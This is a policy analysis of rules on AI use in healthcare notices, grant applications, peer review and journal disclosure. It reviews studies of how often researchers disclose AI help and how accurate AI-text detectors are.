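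The patient can also help check the note. She knows whether she complained about her left knee or her right, though she can't tell whether software has missed a tumour. If the hospital deletes the recording, she and the doctor may have to rely on memory alone to correct the note. The hospital could show her the finished note and make it easy to report mistakes.

Asking for permission at every visit also takes time, and an ill patient may agree because she doesn't want to annoy the doctor. A relative in the room may not want to be recorded. The hospital could instead ask once for standing permission, then remind the patient at each visit that the software is on and that she can have it switched off. It should ask separately before the supplier uses recordings to train its models, since a patient may be happy to be recorded for an accurate note but not for training.

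### Whether patients are told

Richwine and colleagues found that 42% of hospitals used AI to generate messages in patient portals, the websites where patients read results and write to their doctors. They didn't measure how often hospitals told patients about it. In California, a message without an AI notice may have been written by a doctor, generated by AI and reviewed by a doctor, or sent in violation of the law.

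Complaints are unlikely to reveal most violations. Under Texas's HB 149, the attorney general can demand information after receiving a complaint through a website, but a patient whose doctor never mentioned AI may not know she has anything to complain about. The attorney general must also give the provider 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and it isn't clear how a provider could correct a missed notice after the treatment is over. If a court finds that a violation can't be corrected, the penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 instead of $10,000 to $12,000. Patients can't sue under the law.

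Hospitals could check compliance more easily than courts or journals can, because hospitals control much of the software. A messaging system can record whether AI drafted a message, whether a doctor opened it and what she changed. An inspector could randomly sample 300 AI-drafted messages and count how many had either a notice or a recorded review. For AI used in diagnosis, the inspector could measure how often clinicians disclose it by comparing the scan software's records with what patients say they were told.

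### What a patient can do with a notice

One objection to these laws is that a notice shifts responsibility to the patient, the person least able to act on it. A patient waiting for a cancer diagnosis can't judge a false positive rate, and she may have no other hospital nearby. If the software then misses her tumour, the hospital might point out that she knew about the software and went ahead. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of mandated disclosure applies well here, especially if a cautious hospital puts the same sentence about AI on every admission form.

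The usual reply, based on autonomy, is that patients have a right to know how doctors reach decisions about their bodies, even if knowing doesn't change what they choose. Doctors also tell patients about many risks that patients can't assess themselves. And some patients can use the information. They might ask whether the radiologist looked at the whole scan herself, seek a second opinion, or know what to ask for if something later goes wrong.

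Autonomy is a good reason to tell patients, but it doesn't make a notice a safety measure. None of the three laws contains a provision that reduces the provider's responsibility for care because a patient was notified, and a hospital shouldn't approve a weaker tool because patients will hear about it. The autonomy argument also supports specific notices better than vague ones. "We may use AI in your care" gives a patient almost nothing to think about or ask. A more useful notice might say: "Software marked areas of your scan. Dr Patel also read the whole scan herself. You can call this number to ask her about it."

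The second notice might still make some patients trust the result less, an effect researchers have studied in experiments. It would also take more work, because the hospital would first have to decide whether radiologists must read every scan in full. The approval committee should decide this before anyone uses the software.

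## Setting rules for grant applicants and reviewers

A hospital can test an AI tool before its doctors use it, but a research funder sees only the application that a tool may have helped to write. NIH does not approve applicants' use of AI in advance, and its policy does not require them to disclose it. Instead, since 25 September 2025, NIH has banned applications in which AI "substantially developed" even one section and limited each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project, to six applications a year. Both rules appear in notice NOT-OD-25-132 and in NIH's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025).

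### A limit that ignores AI

NIH acted mainly because it feared that investigators who used AI to file dozens of applications in one round would strain its review system. Its cap directly limits each investigator to six applications, not counting those for training and conference grants. NIH can enforce this limit without determining whether AI wrote an application, so investigators gain nothing by hiding their AI use.

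But the cap also limits people who write every word themselves. A researcher with a large laboratory who writes eight proposals without AI can submit only six. NIH expected the cap to affect few people, since only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six proposals in 2024.

But that figure also suggests that the cap can do little about growth spread across many applicants. Suppose that 13 of 1,000 applicants file ten applications each and everyone else files one. A cap of six would remove 52 applications, but if half of the other applicants used AI to write one more each, they would add more than 490. A laboratory with three senior scientists could also submit 18 applications a year by having each of them lead six.

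### How much is "substantially"?

The notice does not define "substantially developed". Suppose a biologist writes a whole grant application herself, then has a chatbot polish the prose. NIH appears to accept this. In reminders published in 2026 with the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases, NIH lists editing and polishing among the things researchers can do with AI, if the relevant policies allow it.

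She might instead give the chatbot her notes, which specify 60 mice, two doses and a 12-week schedule, and have it draft the methods section. The ideas are hers, and NIH says its concern is original ideas, but it can refuse an application over one section, and AI wrote nearly all of this one. Whether NIH would refuse hers may depend on what the chatbot added. If the chatbot also chose the statistical test and decided how to assign mice to groups, it developed part of the experiment as well as the text.

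An applicant might instead ask the chatbot to propose the project's aims, then choose the best three and write the application herself. NIH would have the strongest grounds for refusing this application, although AI wrote very little of it. If NIH's detection software examines wording, it is more likely to flag the methods section than the aims. A clearer rule would depend on who chose the aims, the hypotheses and the main methods.

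The penalties are also vaguely worded. If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to ORI, disallow costs, suspend or end the grant, and withhold future awards. The sentence listing these penalties refers to "the detection of AI" without repeating "substantially", so a cautious applicant could read it as covering AI used only to polish grammar. The 2026 reminders are more relaxed and state that NIH does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible research practices. ORI is still working on more detailed guidance.

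The reminders also advise researchers to describe clearly in their applications how they used AI. This is sensible advice for a biologist who used it only to polish her prose. But if a chatbot drafted her methods section, disclosing this might give NIH the evidence it needs to reject her application.

### One university's certificate

Principal investigators at UCSF sign the certificate as part of the university's internal proposal process. It covers each section as well as the whole application, and investigators also vouch in it that the ideas are their own. NIH's notice describes which applications the agency will refuse, whereas the certificate is a promise by a named investigator, who would find it hard to argue later that she did not know the rule. That matters because NIH's reminders link misconduct to using AI intentionally, knowingly or recklessly in ways that depart from accepted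 practice.

The certificate does not help her decide what counts because it repeats NIH's undefined word. UCSF's summary of the policy on the same page describes the banned applications as "substantially generated" by AI, which is arguably a different test. The application with AI-proposed aims might pass a test about generated text but fail one about developed ideas.

Grant applications are usually the work of a team. If a statistician in another department used a chatbot to write the analysis plan, the principal investigator could unknowingly sign a false certificate about AI use. A university could reduce this risk by having every contributor tell the principal investigator how they used AI, and by asking the investigator specific questions, such as whether AI proposed any of the aims. The answers would still be unverified, but accidental errors would be less likely.

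### What other funders ask

Wellcome, a large British research charity, requires applicants to declare any substantive use of generative AI. Its policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*, includes help with generating ideas or hypotheses among its examples. The biologist could therefore send Wellcome the application with AI-assisted aims if she declared the help, while NIH would probably refuse it. Wellcome would not require her to declare using AI to translate her application, improve its English or shorten it.

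UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, gives the same examples in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. Its wording is softer, since it expects applicants to be transparent and lists substantive uses they "could" declare. Both funders forbid applicants to generate an application, or a section of one, "without human involvement". That phrase isn't much clearer than "substantially", because someone who types a one-line prompt and reads the result has been involved.

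The US National Science Foundation (NSF) encourages disclosure of AI use but does not require it. In its *Notice to Research Community* (2023), NSF explains that it wants to understand how researchers use AI before adding requirements. NSF is now replacing its proposal guide, and comments on the revised draft closed on 27 November 2026, according to the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB, 2026), so applicants should check the new text.

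The European Research Council (ERC) neither bans AI nor requires disclosure. Its *Current position of the ERC Scientific Council on AI* (2023), updated in March 2026, recognises that researchers use AI to brainstorm, search the literature and revise text. It holds the author fully responsible for the result. ERC president Maria Leptin had earlier called a ban "unpoliceable", the news service Science|Business reports in *AI has a place in research, but not in evaluation*.

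| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Ban on applications substantially developed by AI | Ban on generative AI for analysing applications or writing critiques |
| NSF | Disclosure encouraged | Ban on uploading proposals to unapproved tools |
| UKRI | Disclosure of substantive use expected | AI only for refining language, without entering any of the application |
| ERC | No ban and no duty to disclose | Ban on AI for evaluation, but help with language allowed |
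| Wellcome | Disclosure of substantive use required | Ban on entering applications, but side tasks allowed |

Wellcome and UKRI both promise that a declaration will not affect the assessment, and UKRI tells assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. This promise should reduce the disclosure penalty if applicants believe it, but it also stops reviewers from using a declaration as a reason to look harder at a doubtful section. In the model's terms, *v*, the chance that someone acts on the declaration, is close to zero at the assessment stage. Wellcome collects the declarations for monitoring, but they can't show how many of the applicants who use AI declare it.

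These funders can still punish misuse. If UKRI learns of an upheld misconduct allegation, it may reject an application, indefinitely bar a researcher from applying or reclaim unspent money. NSF's definition of research misconduct has explicitly covered fabrication, falsification and plagiarism through AI tools since December 2025, according to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*. These penalties apply only if the applicant has misused AI, so the funder does not have to decide how much AI use is too much.

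### Why reviewers face stricter rules

NIH banned its peer reviewers from using generative AI two years before it restricted applicants. In *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), NIH reasons that a reviewer has to give the tool detailed information about an application to get a useful critique, and that nobody can guarantee where the data will go or who will see them. An applicant who pastes her plan into a chatbot mostly risks exposing her own ideas, but a reviewer risks exposing someone else's, and telling NIH afterwards would not undo the exposure.

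Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement that includes the ban. NIH may permit exceptions, such as for technology that a reviewer needs because of a disability, but the reviewer must tell the official in charge before using it.

Confidentiality can't justify the whole ban, however, because a reviewer could run a model on her own computer without sending the application anywhere. NSF's rule fits the confidentiality argument better because it allows for tools the agency has approved. The ERC's second reason is that reviewers should not delegate their judgement. Its March 2026 guidelines bar them from using AI to summarise a proposal, judge its merit or draft a review, even with a private model.

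The Australian Research Council (ARC) also asks assessors to disclose their AI use and may remove an assessment if it suspects misuse, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. Quickly removing a suspect assessment protects the applicant, but if the suspicion is wrong, she loses an honest expert's opinion.

Rules for individual reviewers may not cover the people who run a funding competition. In the June 2026 revision of the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, UKRI, Wellcome and other British funders said that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that a network of academics had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a UKRI-funded cybersecurity competition before any human read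 them. A funder that wants people to make these decisions should require this in its agreements with anyone who distributes its money.

### Applicants' incentives and the effect of the ban

Applicants may improve their chances of funding by using AI. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals from two American universities, including unfunded ones. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract AI had modified, and compared proposals by the same researcher. At NIH, moving from low to high AI use (the 25th to the 75th percentile) was associated with about a four-percentage-point higher chance of funding, which would be an increase from 20% to 24% for an applicant starting at 20%. They found no significant difference at NSF.

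They also found that proposals with more AI use were closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, the same increase in AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about four percentile points at NIH and five at NSF. AI's writing style probably doesn't explain this, because the measure barely changed when the researchers had AI rewrite older abstracts. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) presented the finding as cause and effect, but applicants may use AI more for their safer projects.

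This gives some support to NIH's concern about originality. It also suggests that NIH's reviewers may contribute to the problem if they reward proposals that resemble previously funded ones.

Nobody seems to have measured whether NIH's ban on substantial use of AI has reduced AI use. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases typical of AI in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release, their frequency rose by 27% at NIH, 52% at NSF and 54% at UKRI. By 2026 it had fallen well below its peak at NSF and UKRI but was still rising at NIH, the only one of the three with such a ban.

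That doesn't show that the ban failed. The data end in mid-2026, and the first applications under the ban went to NIH's advisory councils that May, so few if any of the funded projects could have come from those applications. Naser also warns that newer models may use fewer of these words and that writers may learn to avoid them. A later fall in these words at NIH would therefore be weak evidence that the ban worked.

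NIH does not appear to have published how many applications it has refused under the ban or how many awards it has referred to ORI. In its 2026 reminders, NIH says only that it has "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools. If NIH published annual counts of refusals, referrals and decisions overturned, applicants could see how it interprets "substantially" and whether it enforces the rule.

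### Application numbers since the cap

NIH keeps receiving more grant applications. The councils that met in May 2026 handled a record 33,640, and by September NIH had more than 35,000 under review for January 2027, with the deadlines for small-business grants still to come, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Most review meetings will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half.

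The cap may still have kept the numbers lower than they would otherwise have been. Researchers also had other reasons to apply more often. In the blog post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the NIH reviewer DrugMonkey (2026) reports that success rates fell from about 20% to 13% in the 2025 financial year and describes many well-scored proposals being resubmitted. The number of awards fell again in 2026, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

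Funders elsewhere have also seen large increases in applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) collected figures from 12 funders in six countries, and reports in *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* that applications rose by 17% from 2022 to 2024 and by 57% from 2022 to 2025. Increases ranged from 14% for one British fellowship scheme to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who analysed the figures, think AI played a significant part but accept that they can't yet say how much, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

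NIH could learn more about its six-application cap by comparing how many applications each investigator led before and after it took effect. A cluster of investigators at exactly six would suggest that some would submit more without the cap. If junior colleagues suddenly began leading many more applications, some laboratories might be working around it.

The ERC's 2027 programme has a much tighter limit of one proposal per applicant, with an exception for people whose first proposal was ineligible. In an April 2026 letter, ERC president Leptin wrote that panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but that some now had more than 250. Asking researchers to wait until their ideas were ready had achieved little, so the council also planned to make most unsuccessful applicants with low scores wait an extra year before reapplying.

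Thirteen days later, after complaints from researchers, the ERC withdrew the extra year for most grants. Some applicants would have lost their chance to apply in 2027 because of a score they received in 2025, before the ERC announced the longer wait. A cap is easy to enforce, but a funder should announce it early enough for people to decide which applications to submit under it.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researcher's record. That would make AI-written text less useful but, as they acknowledge, could also favour people who have already won grants. UKRI is trying several other measures from October 2026, including rejection by staff before peer review and interviews for higher-risk awards. At an interview, the biologist would have to explain why she chose her aims and what she would do if the drug had no effect. She might manage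 this even if a chatbot had suggested the aims, but the panel would learn whether she understood the project. Interviews take too much time for 35,000 applications, so a funder would probably have to reserve them for people it was close to funding.

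## Measuring whether authors disclose: the evidence from journals

Funders keep most grant applications confidential, so outsiders can rarely check what applicants say about AI. Journal articles are easier to study because researchers can read them and look for a disclosure statement. Most of the evidence on whether people comply with disclosure rules therefore comes from journals.

### What journals ask for

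*Science* banned AI-generated text for ten months in 2023 before switching to disclosure, and few journals ban AI now. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026) classified the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them (70%) required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. One of the two permissive journals said it didn't ask for disclosure because its office couldn't screen for AI tools consistently.

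Most journals with a disclosure rule want the statement in the paper itself, often in the methods section or the acknowledgements. A few ask for it in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it.

Policies, such as those of *Science* and Elsevier, also differ in how much AI editing they exempt from disclosure. Matsubara (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* that the common exemption for grammar and spelling checks leaves the criteria unclear. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026).

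### Disclosure rates and compliance

The disclosure rate is the share of works that include a statement of AI use. It doesn't show what share of the people who used AI disclosed it, which is closer to what people mean by compliance. A count of declarations in court filings has the same limitation.

Measuring compliance requires an estimate of how many authors used AI, including those who did not disclose it. Researchers can run detection software on each paper, which may wrongly flag individual authors, or estimate AI use across thousands of papers at once.

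### Estimating AI use from word counts

He and Bu's main method relies on the fact that AI models use some words much more often than people do. It works roughly like this, with invented numbers:

1. Researchers collect text that people wrote and text that an AI model produced, and count the adjectives in each. "Intricate" might account for 100 of every million adjectives in the human text and 1,100 in the AI text.
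2. They count the same word in the papers they want to study, and find 300 per million.
3. They work out which mixture of the two would give that count. If AI produced a share *a* of the text, the expected count is 100(1 − *a*) + 1,100*a*. This equals 300 when *a* is 0.2, or 20%.
4. They do this for all the adjectives together. Different words suggest slightly different shares, so a computer finds the one share that makes the whole set of counts most likely.

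Researchers don't have to decide whether any particular author used AI. An author who has always liked the word "intricate" makes little difference to the result, because the sample of human writing already includes work by people like her.

An estimate of 20% could mean that AI wrote 200 of 1,000 abstracts, or that it rewrote a fifth of the text in all of them. He and Bu treat their estimate as the share of papers with AI content. If many authors use AI lightly, the estimate may understate how many have something to disclose.

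Another approach needs no sample of AI text. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, projected the pre-2023 trend for 31 words associated with AI. In 2025 these words appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words in engineering abstracts, compared with a projected 27.0. Four similarly formal words that AI is not known to favour fell below their trend, so academic writing had not simply become more formal.

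Cokyasar's figures also support Naser's warning that the telltale words change. As a group, the 31 words peaked in June 2025 and then declined, but "additionally" fell 28% between the first and second halves of that year while "robust" rose 32%.

He and Bu checked their results with two other word-based methods and a commercial detector, and all three showed similar trends. But methods that show similar trends can still give different estimates of the level of AI use. One team first estimated that AI had affected at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. Its new method, which estimates the actual share instead of a minimum, put the figure for the same year at 31%, according to a Chinese news report by Wang (2026), *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*. Monnerat (2026) reports in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* that the new estimates for full papers are 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. These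 figures cover only open-access biomedical papers in English, and they include papers in which AI only fixed the grammar.

### One paper in a thousand and one user in 40

He and Bu also searched 164,579 full papers for disclosure statements. Software first looked for phrases such as the name of an AI tool near the word "used". An AI model then classified those passages to separate authors who had used AI for writing from those who were only studying it. Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing.

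He and Bu also report one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use. This is compatible with the 0.1% figure, which is a share of all papers from 2023 to early 2025, because the one in 40 is a share only of papers estimated to have used AI in the first quarter of 2025. By that quarter, the disclosure rate among all papers had reached 0.43%. Multiplying that rate by 40 gives an estimated AI use rate of about 17%.

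The one-in-40 figure is quite uncertain. He and Bu had only 4,513 full papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most about 19 statements. With so few, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about one in 25 and one in 70. The figure depends even more on the estimate of AI use. If 77% of authors had used AI, as in the biomedical papers, the same disclosure rate would mean only about one user in 180 disclosed it.

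He and Bu's sample may also have missed many disclosures. Two-thirds of the full papers came from journals in which more than 75% of articles were open access, though such journals published only 27% of the papers in the wider data set. Cokyasar drew a random sample of engineering articles that included subscription journals, and weighted it to match the whole field. He found that 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025 disclosed AI writing help. Cokyasar attributes the difference between his results and He and Bu's mainly to Elsevier's subscription articles, which often carry a disclosure statement. The later dates of his articles probably explain some of the difference too, since he found only one article from 2023 with a disclosure.

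### Journals with and without policies

He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI-written text between journals with AI policies and those without. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported this result as no difference in disclosure rates, but the test compared AI use.

Nearly all of the policies allow AI use, so AI text could grow as fast at journals with a disclosure rule as anywhere else, even if every author obeyed the rule. The result is therefore better evidence that disclosure rules don't deter AI use than that authors ignore them.

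Even as a test of deterrence, the comparison has several weaknesses. He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so they may have counted a 2023 paper under a rule introduced in late 2024. Papers also take months to reach print. Journals that saw more AI use may have been quicker to write a policy, which could hide any reduction that followed. Authors often resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, so a strict journal's rule could affect papers that eventually appear in a journal without one.

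The test also does not rule out a sizeable difference. The average growth rates were about 4% a month with a policy and 6% without. If those rates were real and lasted two years, AI text would grow to 2.7 times its starting level with a policy and 4.1 times without. The monthly figures were too noisy to distinguish this gap from no difference, although the two groups' overall trends looked similar.

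He and Bu suggest that policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose, because the disclosure rate rose over time. But *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that their analysis doesn't show that policies caused the rise. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with policies, which is close to the share of all journals that have policies. A fairer test would compare disclosure rates in journals with and without policies, before and after each policy began.

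Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detection tool on material submitted to ten cancer journals. The journals banned AI from peer review in late 2023, which allows a before-and-after comparison, though of reviewers under a ban rather than of disclosure by authors. After the ban, the number of flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34, then began rising again. The researchers describe this as a fall of more than 50%, but their own counts show a fall of about 26%. A drop of 12 comments could easily be chance, so the ban may have had a brief effect or none.

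### Answers on submission forms

Two studies had access to submissions as well as published papers. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, has required authors to disclose and describe their AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%). Of those who disclosed, 87% had used it to improve their writing, 7.5% for translation and 6.1% for generating data and output.

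The JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, began asking authors direct questions about AI in 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues' *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* reports that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) submitted to 13 journals. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) gives a later overall figure of 3.3%.

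Both rates are many times higher than He and Bu's 0.1%. A direct question could explain this, because an author who has to click "yes" or "no" can't forget the rule, and a false "no" is more deliberate than leaving out a sentence. But submissions differ from published papers in other ways, and these studies also counted uses other than writing.

Researchers have counted disclosures at *JAMA Network Open* both on its forms and in print, which allows a closer comparison. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 15 (0.2%) of the 7,251 articles the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025 disclosed AI help with writing in their acknowledgements.

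Part of that gap comes from how the two groups counted. Leaving out 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT, would raise the printed rate to about 0.3% if the journal published evenly over the period. Across all the JAMA Network journals, about 58% of the declared uses were for language, editing or drafting. Applying that share to the 4.1% suggests that about 2.4% of submissions declared AI help with writing, still eight times the adjusted printed rate.

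The journal may have rejected a larger share of the papers with declared AI use, and many papers submitted in 2025 had not yet been published. Some authors may also have ticked "yes" without a statement reaching print, so an institution that copies this system should make the form generate the printed statement.

### Whether the way of asking matters

The published studies differ in year, field and method, but together they suggest that authors disclose more often when a journal gives them a specific place to do it.

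| Study | Works | Where authors disclosed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published papers, 2023 to early 2025 | Text of the paper | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | Published medical articles, 2022 to early 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | Medical submissions, 2023 to 2025 | Required questions | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Published engineering articles, 2025 | Text of the paper | 3.7% |
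| AlFayyad and colleagues | Medical submissions, 2024 | Required disclosure at submission | 5.7% |

Cokyasar's comparison of publishers is some of the best evidence on disclosure. In 2025, 7.0% of the Elsevier articles he sampled carried a statement disclosing AI use, compared with 2.2% at MDPI and 1.4% at both IEEE and Wiley. He found none at the American Chemical Society or the Royal Society of Chemistry. Elsevier asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, and he thinks this largely explains the difference. The articles were all in engineering and from the same year, but authors at different publishers may still have used AI at different rates.

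Elsevier's rate is also higher than BMJ Group's, so a question on a form isn't the only way to prompt people. The comparison is loose because the Elsevier articles are later and from another field.

Computer scientists disclose far more often than medical researchers. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI. They found them in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference that let authors disclose in the text or on a checklist. The separate section may explain some of the difference, but the EMNLP papers were also older and had already passed review. Both rates are so far above the medical ones that the authors' field probably matters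 more than the form of disclosure. Computer scientists may use AI more and be less embarrassed to say so.

Nobody seems to have tested different forms or wordings by assigning them to authors at random. A large publisher could do this cheaply by asking a third of authors whether they had used AI, giving a third a list of tasks to tick, and only reminding the rest of the policy. Random assignment should make AI use about the same in each group, so a difference in disclosure rates would show the effect of the wording. The publisher could confirm that AI use was similar by comparing word frequencies across the three groups.

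### What share of users disclose

In *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, AlFayyad and colleagues compare their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers say they have used AI in their research. If those figures applied to BMJ Group's authors, between one in five AI users (5.7 ÷ 28) and one in thirteen (5.7 ÷ 76) would have disclosed their use.

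But a survey about ever having used AI counts people, whereas a disclosure rate counts manuscripts. Suppose that 100 researchers write four papers each, and that 50 of them have used AI, each on only one paper. Then 50 of the 400 papers, or 12.5%, involved AI. A disclosure rate of 5.7% would mean that nearly half of those papers disclosed it, instead of the one in nine that the survey figure implies.

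Surveys can also count uses that need no disclosure. A researcher who once asked a chatbot to explain a statistical test has used AI in her research, but she may have nothing to declare in her next paper.

Co-authorship has the opposite effect, making the survey figures understate the share of manuscripts on which AI was used. The BMJ Group manuscripts had nearly nine authors on average. If each of nine authors independently had a 5% chance of using AI on a manuscript, at least one of them would have used it on 37% of manuscripts. The person who fills in the disclosure form might not know that a co-author used AI.

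Estimates based on text have the advantage of counting papers instead of people. Evanko and Di Natale's tool flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the cancer journals in 2024, the same year as the BMJ Group study. This table shows the share of AI users who would have disclosed their use if BMJ Group's authors had used AI at each estimated rate.

| Source of the estimate | Share using AI | Share of users who disclosed |
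|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, 2024 | 23% | 25% |
| Lowest survey | 28% | 20% |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | 31% | 18% |
| Biomedical full papers, 2024 | 52% | 11% |
| Highest survey | 76% | 8% |

Perhaps between one in nine and one in four AI users disclosed it on the form, if the text-based estimates are about right. Some of the others may have broken no rule, because word counts can't distinguish exempt grammar checks from editing that authors should disclose. Alex Glynn, a data scientist quoted in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundaries. That would make compliance easier to measure, but it would also produce many more disclosures of trivial uses.

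Researchers' own accounts suggest far higher compliance than the other studies do. In a survey by Oxford University Press, nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the extent of their AI use, which would mean about half did, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). The survey covered about 2,600 researchers, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). People may overstate their honesty, and those who ignore disclosure rules may be less likely to answer a publisher's survey about them. Confusion may explain many of the failures to disclose, since 74% were unclear about when they should do so, according to Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026).

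### What the statements tell readers

A journal could raise its disclosure rate without learning much more about how authors use AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 ICLR submissions that AI had helped with language but played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but the authors had evidently copied the wording or let a chatbot write it.

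Most disclosure statements concern the uses readers care about least. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary it was to disclose various uses of AI. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02 and proposing hypotheses 3.54, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors probably use AI for editing much more often, but they may also be more willing to admit it.

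Medical education journals show a similar pattern at a much lower rate. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%) from the first half of 2025, including a few that said the authors had not used AI. The statements averaged 43 words and usually named the tool, but tended to say only that it had "improved" or "enhanced" the text.

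Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend that journals require disclosure for a short list of tasks, such as generating data or proposing hypotheses, and make it optional for editing. Under this rule, a journal's disclosure rate might fall sharply even if authors became more honest. Editors would also receive fewer statements and have more reason to read each one.

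## Checking whether a declaration is true

Permission rules and disclosure rules both depend on users being honest, and users can sign a false declaration of non-use. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed with high confidence as mainly AI-written. The admissions office did not screen essays for AI, so applicants risked little by signing falsely.

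An institution can check a declaration by analysing the text, planting a marker in documents it hands out, asking for records or questioning the author.

### How text detectors work

Older detectors use a language model to estimate how likely each word in a text is, given the words before it. AI-written text tends to contain fewer unlikely words than human writing. Commercial detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram are instead trained on large collections of human and AI texts.

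NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, used the AI-text detector Pangram in 2026. According to the conference, Pangram divides a document into passages of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the chance that each one contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 75%. The score is the share of passages flagged, so a paper with seven of its ten passages flagged scores 70%. A flagged passage can include sentences written by a person, so a score of 70% doesn't mean AI wrote 70% of the words.

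General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text too. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but independent tests have also found very few false positives.

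The results of those tests vary much more on how much AI text detectors miss. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. An older version of Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts, but missed between 6.5% and 79.8% of the rewrites, depending on which model produced them.

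Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, compared AI-polished abstracts with abstracts that AI wrote from the full article. This table gives their results for papers from 2013 to 2015 alongside those of the other two studies.

| Study | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI texts |
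| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% of fully AI texts |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8% of rewrites |
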